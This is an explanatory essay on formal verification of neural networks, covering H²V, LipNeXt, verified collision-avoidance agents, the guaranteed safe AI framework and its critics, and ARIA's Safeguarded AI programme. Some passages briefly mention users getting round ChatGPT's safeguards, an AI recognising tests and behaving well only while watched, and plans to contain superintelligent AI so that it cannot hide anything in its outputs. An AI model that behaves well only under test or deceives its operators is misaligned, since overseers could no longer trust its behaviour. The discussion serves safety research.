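Each sample requires one run of the network. With v = 0.1, adding a parameter multiplies the computation by ten, as would switching to a network that takes ten times as long to run. The number of parameters in the perturbation therefore matters more than the size of the network, although size can have an indirect effect if the larger network's margin changes more steeply and H is higher. The method would be unworkable against independent noise in every pixel, because the perturbation would then have about 150,000 parameters for an ordinary ImageNet photograph.

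Two settings that are close together in the square can be far apart on the single line, so sampling one may give no information about the other. H²V therefore repeats some work, but its search is simpler.

Zhang and colleagues tested H²V on vision transformers and on ImageNet classifiers from ResNet34 to ResNet152, which has about 60 million parameters. They describe its scalability as state of the art for geometric perturbations. They also tested it on video classifiers, using the Kinetics and UCF101 datasets, and say they are the first to validate large video networks against such perturbations. Video suits the method if the same rotation applies to every frame, because a longer clip then adds computation but no rotation parameters. The abstract reports neither run times nor the share of images that passed, so it shows that the method runs on these networks but not how robust they are.

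### The price of an estimated H

The bound holds only if the H in the formula is at least as large as the true value, which nobody knows for a large network. H²V estimates H from the samples and refines the estimate as it runs. The steepest change between samples can never exceed the true maximum, so an estimate taken directly from the samples is either right or too low.

An estimate of H that is too low can produce a false guarantee. With two parameters, v = 0.3, a gap of 0.16 and an estimated H of 1, the formula gives a minimum margin of 0.017 and the network passes. If the true H is 2, the margin could fall to about −0.27 between the samples, which would mean a wrong classification. Bound propagation can't fail in this way, because its bounds are sound.

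Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and report an incorrect result. They identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and outside those conditions they rely on heuristics to reduce the risk of error. They call what the method does "validation", presumably to distinguish it from verification in the strict sense.

They also looked for errors directly, on problems from VNN-COMP and SoundnessBench, and found none. SoundnessBench contains networks with known counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, so a tool that reports one of these networks as robust has made an error. This is good evidence that errors are uncommon, but it is itself a form of testing, and finding no errors in 300 independent cases, for example, would still be consistent with an error rate of 1%. The SoundnessBench networks in the 2025 competition also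 had only 1.7 million parameters. For a transformer with 300 million, there is usually no exact verifier to check the results against.

Other groups have made similar compromises. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, also has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A well-tested estimate may be more useful to an aircraft manufacturer than a proof attempt that never finishes, but a regulator should not treat an estimate as equivalent to a proof.

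### Networks built to be certified

Researchers can also keep the certainty and change the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers with one and two billion parameters, designed so that a certificate takes hardly any extra computation. The design controls the Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the margin is m, no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the answer.

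Multiplying the upper limits on K for each layer gives an upper limit for the whole network. In an ordinary network, this product is too large to be useful. If each of 50 layers could stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product would be more than 600 million. LipNeXt uses only operations that never stretch a change, such as rotations of the internal data, shifts of the image and absolute values, so K is at most 1 however many layers there are.

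The network with two billion parameters classified 57% of ImageNet images correctly. For 41.2% of images, the answer was both correct and provably robust to changes of length 36/255, or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for changes of length 1. It classified 41% of images correctly and had proofs for 22.4%, while the best earlier network of this type in their comparison had proofs for 14.2%.

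The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and everyday changes are very large by this measure. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 spread evenly over them moves each value by less than 0.003, while raising the brightness by 0.05 is a change of length 19. LipNeXt's certificates therefore don't cover modest lighting changes, let alone a rotation of several degrees.

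LipNeXt is the stronger result for anyone who needs an unconditional proof against small arbitrary changes and can train a network from scratch. H²V is more useful to an engineer who already has a network and wants to know whether a tilted camera will cause errors. Neither proves unconditionally that a large, ordinary network can withstand realistic changes in its surroundings.

### Robots, language models and agents

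Lomuscio wants to extend verification to much more general systems. His website lists a multimodal theme from 2025 onwards that includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. For autonomous agents, he aims to develop methods that cover perception, memory and learning in uncertain environments. He does not list large language models as a separate theme.

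H²V could plausibly help with part of this. If the instruction to a robot stays fixed and only the camera angle and lighting vary, there are still only a few parameters to vary, and the size of the model mainly affects how much computation each run takes. But such a check would cover only a single decision. Once the robot has moved, it sees a new image that depends on what it did, and errors can build up over many steps.

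Varying the instruction is harder because text has no equivalent of a small rotation. There is nothing halfway between "stop" and "start", so testing the model on some sentences puts no limit on how it responds to others. Even the harmless rewordings are too many to test. A 20-word request with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, and trying them all at a thousand runs per second would take 3,000 years.

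The clearest statement on language models comes from *Spec27*, a post by Safe Intelligence's chief executive, Willmott, launching the company's product for AI agents. He wrote that formal verification methods for image and tabular models "don't translate well" to applications built on language models, even narrow ones, because of the size of the models and of the space of possible inputs. He added that testers often have no access to the model and that a tiny change in the input might cause a massive change in the output. Safe Intelligence and its customers face all of these obstacles, while a model's developer, or anyone using a model with downloadable weights, faces all but the lack of access.

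Spec27 therefore generates varied and hostile test inputs from the customer's description of the agent. It connects to the agent as a user would, without access to its code. To keep the variations relevant, it checks that they stay close in meaning to the original request.

In a conference talk, *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, Willmott (2026) said that such a description can include examples of good answers, company rules, the terms that the business uses, what each type of user may do, and how many typing errors the agent should tolerate. Without these terms, a test generator might swap "gross profit" for "gross sales", which a language model could treat as similar although they mean different things to an accountant.

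One of his examples is a rule that a customer-support agent must never give a discount of more than 10%. Willmott asked how anyone could "test for sure that a rule is never violated" and answered, "It's pretty hard." A simpler way to enforce this particular rule is to have the payment system reject any larger discount. Engineers can verify a short conventional program like that with established methods, however large the language model that sends it requests.

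## How do his views compare with proposals for guaranteed safe AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. This would mean proving much more than that a network recognises a runway. Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Another co-author, Clark Barrett of Stanford, helped to create the verification tool Marabou.

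Lomuscio is not one of the seventeen authors, and he leads none of the 22 theory projects listed on the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which pursues one version of the idea. A brief web search found no statement by him on the framework, the programme, existential risk or AI regulation. He may still have made one, and if he hasn't, we can't infer his views from that. His technical work can still be compared with the framework.

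### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework adds three components to the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must show that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model would describe the power stations, lines and demand, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in 10,000 per year.

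Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong, either a sound upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. Their other two conditions are harder to meet. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all the system's future effects that matter for the specification and, where possible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

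Like Lomuscio, Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, but they worry about different failures. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users still got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. This last worry hardly applies to the networks that Lomuscio verifies, such as runway classifiers, because they don't form plans that they could hide during a test.

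They do see a role for testing. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But the conditions can change, for example if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but bridge engineers achieved the improvement largely with approximate models and generous safety margins.

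### Two aircraft and an unpredictable pilot

The closest parallel in Lomuscio's work is *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, which he wrote with Akintunde, Botoeva and Kouvaros in 2020 and expanded in 2022. It concerns a neural network that repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state. "Non-deterministic" means that the same action can lead to several states.

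Their main example is a variant of VerticalCAS, a research system that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Every second it issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The inputs are the height of the other aircraft relative to the pilot's own, the pilot's rate of climb, and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. Equations of motion update these inputs. The environment is non-deterministic because pilots can respond to the same advisory with different accelerations.

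With h as the relative height in feet, a typical specification is:

AG≤10 (h < −100 or h > 100)

This is a bounded version of the AG operator from model checking. It means that in every possible run, the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten steps.

Suppose the other aircraft is 130 feet above and the pilot is climbing at 10 feet per second. The current advisory lets the pilot either keep climbing at that rate or accelerate upwards at 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot keeps the same rate, the gap is 110 feet after two seconds. If the pilot accelerates during the first second, the gap is 116 feet at the end of it and the climb rate is 18 feet per second, so after two seconds the gap is at most 98 feet. The formula is therefore false, because it has to hold for every response the model allows.

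To check such formulas, Akintunde and colleagues write the network as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, as Lomuscio and Maganti did in 2017. They add the equations for the environment and repeat both for each step. For a network of 100 neurons, ten steps can mean encoding up to 1,000 neurons, and a pilot with three possible responses per second could produce 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. A parallel version divides the branches among processors. Akintunde and colleagues also proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system will ever reach a dangerous state.

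All three components of the later framework are already there:

| Component | Collision avoidance | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Motion of two aircraft and a set of pilot responses | All effects of the AI that matter for the specification |
| Specification | Vertical separation for ten steps | A level of risk that society accepts |
| Verifier | Mixed-integer optimisation | Any method that gives a proof, a limit on probability or a converging estimate |

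The example works because its world is simple. The network receives exact numbers instead of a camera image, so nobody has to specify what an aircraft looks like, which was the difficulty with the landing systems. The method also gives only a yes or no answer. A pilot response that occurs once in a million flights counts as much as a common one, so the method can't produce a failure rate for a regulator to compare with an accepted level of risk.

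Lomuscio and his company also work mainly on narrow models, such as those used in aviation and finance, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues are chiefly concerned with highly capable AI, including systems more intelligent than people. Proving that a runway detector still works after a change in brightness does not protect against an AI that tries to deceive its operators.

Dalrymple nevertheless saw Lomuscio's field as part of the foundation for guaranteed safe AI. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which set out ARIA's reasons for entering the area, he cited work on branch and bound and the VNN-COMP competition as signs that formal methods increasingly apply to neural networks. He also conceded that "formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible".

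His plan was to avoid having to do so. In July 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers use inside a containment vessel. Under the plan, the AI works in a sealed environment, and its products can leave only if it proves that they meet set criteria. A product might be software that contains small neural networks, each with a single job "so that you can check what they do". Lomuscio's verifiers do this kind of checking, so his methods could help with the plan even though they can't verify the large AI itself.

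### Is formal verification overrated?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argued that even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also pointed out that computers round numbers, while proofs usually treat them as exact.

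His point about size applies to any attempt to verify language models or large robot models directly, but much less to the image classifiers Lomuscio usually works on. LipNeXt is that large and can still be verified, but only because its designers built it for certification.

The point about rounding applies to Lomuscio's proofs. One of the Boeing results covered noise of 0.00000001 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the network uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers in the upper half of that range are about 0.00000006 apart. A bright pixel cannot change by so little, so the proof is about an idealised network that computes with exact numbers. But if a network's margin is 0.1 and rounding can shift it by at most 0.0001, a proof based on exact numbers still holds for the real computation, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls such conclusions "completely irrelevant".

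Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection is that users of the world model have to establish that it matches reality closely enough, so the framework has "just moved" the problem. He would rather people examined the possible threats directly. Any proof applied to a physical machine seems to face this problem, because engineers' confidence in it depends on measurements and on the accuracy of the model, and both are uncertain. For example, the proof about the two aircraft covers a pilot who does the opposite of what the advisory says only if the model includes that response.

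Lomuscio's basic robustness results need only a defined set of changes to an image, not a model of the world. The objection applies to them when someone treats that set as a description of real conditions. It applies more strongly to the moving-camera proofs, which assume a flat scene, and to the results on neural agents.

Dalrymple replies that a world model doesn't have to predict what will happen. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that nobody could use one to forecast the weather in fifteen years, but that it might support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. He expects the model's assumptions to be compact, because successful scientific theories usually are, and thinks that thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit them with the help of AI. This is plausible for power grids, where the physics is well understood, but less convincing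 where the outcome depends on how people behave.

DNA synthesis shows the difference between a broad and a narrow specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine that makes only sequences from an approved list would need a far simpler proof, although biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list. Similarly, to defend against pandemics, Dalrymple would verify that an automated factory makes protective masks and nothing else, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless.

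Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can stay safe by building only AI tools that answer questions, because someone will turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action is best, connecting the answer to a robot and repeating the process. Lomuscio's case for verifying a landing system avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the world using AI only as a tool.

### Getting AI to write the code

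In a November talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using powerful neural networks to write conventional software instead of deploying the networks themselves. A person writes the specification, and the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A small proof checker, which Tegmark said takes only 300 lines of Python, then checks the proof, so nobody has to read it or trust the AI.

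In his group's tests, AI succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, on 44% in Rust and on 27% in Lean. For the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are a year old and probably understate what current models can do. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so the 27% rate in Lean means many wasted attempts, not that 73% of accepted programs are faulty.

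Tegmark's group is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. People can state the requirements for such software exactly, for instance that only the intended recipient can decrypt a message, but they can't do the same for recognising a runway. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to remain worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If he is right about vision, aircraft will still need trained networks, and Lomuscio's methods to check them.

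### Dalrymple changes course

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with both a political and a technical aim. Dalrymple wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* describes the gatekeeper as an AI system tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents.

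In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme and redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. By the end of April 2026 he had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), and he is now its technical adviser.

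Dalrymple has not ruled out the original plan on technical grounds. In the July interview, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he still thought engineers could contain a superintelligent AI and extract useful work from it, provided that people could reliably audit the specifications. Each problem would need a single correct answer, so that the AI had no freedom to hide anything in it. A request for a mask design, for example, might come with some 50 tie-breaking rules, such as a preference for the smoothest shape. He guessed that tasks accounting for 5% to 12% of GDP could take this form.

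He gave up on international agreement to use such methods. He cited reports of a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, an effort he thinks removes the incentive to slow down together. He also said the tools would come too late to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence. They would have had to be ready already, and in 2022 he had expected them to take five to ten years.

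He has also become much more optimistic about AI, and puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour in January 2026, he argued that the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes it much easier to get an AI to behave well. He now expects well-behaved AI systems to use proofs to cooperate against rogue ones. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with successive models, and he admits he can't pass it on, so it gives others little reason to drop verification.

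The programme continues until the end of 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware, including code used on millions of Android devices. In autumn 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further funding call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses.

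ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent. It also cancelled the planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. The new focus makes the world model easier to write, because software follows exact rules, unlike roads or hospitals.

### Cheaper proofs

Under Ammann's updated plan, AI would do most of the work of finding proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives particular attention to neural certificates, which AI can search for and a small, trusted program can check. One kind assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number is zero or less at the start, can never rise, and is positive in every dangerous state, then the system can never reach one of those states, however long it runs. If AI could find such a certificate for the two aircraft, it would remove the ten-step limit.

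In 2026, AI produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, which makes this plan more realistic. Proving may soon take much less work, at least where the requirement is already exact. Choosing the requirement is a separate task. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof will be valid.

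Ammann therefore expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people audit both. For Lomuscio's landing systems, AI might find tighter bounds or faster verification methods, but engineers would still have to decide which changes in light and camera position to cover and how large an error in the aircraft's estimated position to accept.
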